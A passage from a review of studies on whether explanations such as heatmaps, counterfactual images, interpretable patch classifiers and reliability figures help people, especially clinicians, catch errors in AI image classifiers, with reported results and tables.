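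A heatmap doesn't help a user catch the error when a classifier mistakes a Bernese mountain dog for a Gordon setter. The heat covers the dog, as it should, so the user has to know how the two breeds differ, which is the same knowledge she would need to name the breed without the map. Fok and Weld think that AI errors with plausible explanations are common, and that explanations which clearly expose a mistake are rare.

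Many medical tasks lie between these cases. A small bleed in a head scan may be hard to find but easy to recognise, so a mark on the right spot lets a doctor check it quickly instead of searching for it. This may be why annotated brain scans produced some of the clearest gains among clinicians. However, the doctor still has to search the whole scan to catch a bleed that the AI missed.

Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that nobody had tested their theory on highlighted image patches, which reveal much less than a path does. Their simulated explanations were also always accurate. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) also argue that saliency methods don't let physicians verify a prediction. Similar training images give users something to compare, but this helps only if they can see the relevant difference.

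### Explanations as a sign of competence

On a rival account, people seldom examine explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people form a general impression of an AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the AI. An explanation can improve that impression whatever it contains.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about explanations that are hard to use. If overreliance depends on the effort of checking, such an explanation should leave it about the same. If people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, overreliance should rise. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by writing out the AI's path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to trace through a maze. Participants overrelied more with the list than with the highlighted path, but no more than with the prediction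 alone. In a further experiment, participants were willing to give up about 19 more credits of pay, out of 100, for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues for photographs also suggest that people do not treat just any heatmap as a sign that the classifier is competent. Heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier did not clearly increase how often people accepted wrong labels on ImageNet or on dog breeds.

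Other evidence favours the rival account. Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students to make a total of 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The students seem to have found advice more persuasive when it was explained, whether or not it was correct. The effort of checking explanations would not predict this on its own, because an explanation that is too hard to check should have no effect.

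Each account may be right about a different kind of explanation. Fluent text reads like an argument, and in the chest X-ray experiment, written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with wrong advice, while heatmaps did not. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar tendency with visual puzzles. People who saw explanations from a language model recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave its answer. The differences between the types of help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Adding heatmaps to the AI's answer did not measurably improve accuracy.

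### Making people think before they accept

If people don't examine explanations, a designer can try to get them to. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements with figures for carbohydrates and flavour, not with heatmaps.

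In the first design, people gave their own answer and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they clicked a button to see it. The table compares these three designs, taken together, with two ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and explanation at once. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Shown at once | Designs that prompt thinking |
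|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | | 64% | 48% |

Overreliance fell by a quarter, but people still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy didn't improve either. The published averages imply that their gains on those meals were offset by a drop in accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals the AI got right. With a model that is wrong only one time in ten, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

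The designs that prompt thinking had other drawbacks. People rated them as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. On the whole task, including the replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort caught significantly more errors. Waiting 30 seconds per image would add 50 minutes to a list of 100 X-rays.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than the other two. Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will catch the AI's errors. In a skin cancer task in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants' initial answers were right in 53% of 750 cases. After they saw the AI's prediction, their accuracy rose on the cases the AI got right and fell on those it got wrong.

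Answering first may also make clinicians cling to their own diagnosis. *Calibrating Reliance* attributes their neglect of good advice to this kind of anchoring. A design that discourages acceptance could therefore lead clinicians to accept less bad advice but neglect more good advice, which was the more harmful error in the paper's experiments.

Cabitza and colleagues, who wrote that paper, have also proposed "frictional" designs, which are meant to slow the user down, and "judicial" ones, which present the case for competing diagnoses instead of a single recommendation. Fok and Weld think that showing evidence for and against several options may keep people from fixating on one, but warn that designs that force people to think take more time and effort. Grad-CAM would be a poor basis for a judicial display because its maps for similar diagnoses often overlap heavily. Clinical evidence for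 designs that make doctors think harder is limited, since the two positive safety results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues came from small studies.

### Images of what would change the prediction

For the misidentified dog, a counterfactual image might add the white chest of a Bernese mountain dog, which shows the user what to look for as well as where. In principle, this makes checking easier for someone who doesn't know the breeds.

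In the main comparison with heatmaps, 118 lay participants trusted counterfactual X-rays more than maps made with LIME or LRP. This does not show that the counterfactuals would have helped them reject more wrong predictions, and greater trust could just as well make them reject fewer.

Unlike heatmaps, counterfactual images usually require a second model to generate them, and that model may change details unrelated to the classifier's decision. The user then has to compare two images and decide which differences matter. A convincing image of a diseased lung also doesn't prove that the patient's lung is healthy, because the classifier may be wrong about what separates healthy lungs from diseased ones.

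### Classifiers whose marked regions are the evidence

Some classifiers, such as the patch network for chest X-rays, compute their prediction directly from the regions they mark. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested one with ophthalmologists. It screens for early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes.

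The classifier is a version of BagNet that averages the scores of overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels. Training minimises

classification error + λ Σ |A_c(i, j)|

where A_c(i, j) is the evidence for class c at one position. The second term penalises evidence anywhere in the map, so the network learns to concentrate it in a few patches, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The screen then shows boxes around up to 12 patches with the strongest evidence of disease.

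About 95% of the boxes on images that ophthalmologists had annotated contained a sign of the disease, compared with 66% of boxes drawn from Guided Backpropagation on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged 60 images in each of three conditions. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on 75% of them.

| | No AI | Prediction and confidence | Prediction, confidence and boxes |
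|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Seconds per image | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy again came from the prediction. The boxes added 2.8 points overall and 11.6 points for mild disease, but neither increase was significant. Djoumessi and colleagues report that explanations improved accuracy on difficult cases, but this is true only in comparison with working without AI.

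The saving of about four seconds per image was significant and fits the idea that the boxes made checking easier. Faster decisions could also mean that doctors checked less. But on images the classifier got wrong, their accuracy was almost the same with boxes as with the prediction alone (p = 0.95), so there was no sign that the boxes led them to accept more errors or helped them catch more. Each condition had only 90 judgements of wrongly classified images, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

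The classifier's false alarms suggest why errors are hard to catch even when the marks are faithful. Two clinicians inspected 30 healthy images that the classifier had confidently labelled as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A doctor who checked the marked spot would find an abnormality and might therefore accept the wrong prediction.

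This design also reduces accuracy somewhat. The interpretable classifier detected 70.9% of the diseased eyes in the main test set, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network. That is about 100 more missed cases among 1,838, partly offset by slightly fewer false alarms, though Djoumessi and colleagues call the two models comparable. Small patches suit early retinopathy because its signs are tiny, but Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor when lesions cover much of the retina.

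### The model's record on similar cases

A system can show how often the model has been right on similar cases instead of explaining its prediction. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to physicians, based on an experiment with 272 participants. It reports that showing the model's record on similar cases improved decisions, but showing its overall accuracy did not.

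*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original study, which did not use images or physicians. Online participants read tables of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 people, and the model was right about 32 of them (80%).

To calculate the model's record on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the screen showed the model's accuracy for the person's group, such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy.

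| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. People who saw the record on similar cases were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone, but the published standard errors suggest that this difference could be due to chance. Confidence scores did at least as well and are much simpler to produce, because most classifiers already calculate them.

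Gurney and colleagues describe the AI's record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which is hard to reconcile with the original results. The original study deliberately included four wrong predictions for which both the confidence score and the record were misleadingly high. People who saw either figure accepted these errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. Those who saw the record accepted slightly fewer of them than those who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant. Both figures did help people reject the four errors for which the figures were low.

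The drawback of a reliability figure is that people follow it even when it is wrong. The figure is quick to read, but calculating it requires enough cases with known answers. With images, it is also hard to decide which cases are similar. If a program compares X-rays by the classifier's own feature maps, it may group images that carry the same hospital mark. The classifier's record on that group could look excellent because the mark predicted the diagnosis in the past, and a doctor would then see a high figure even for a patient for whom the mark predicts the wrong diagnosis.
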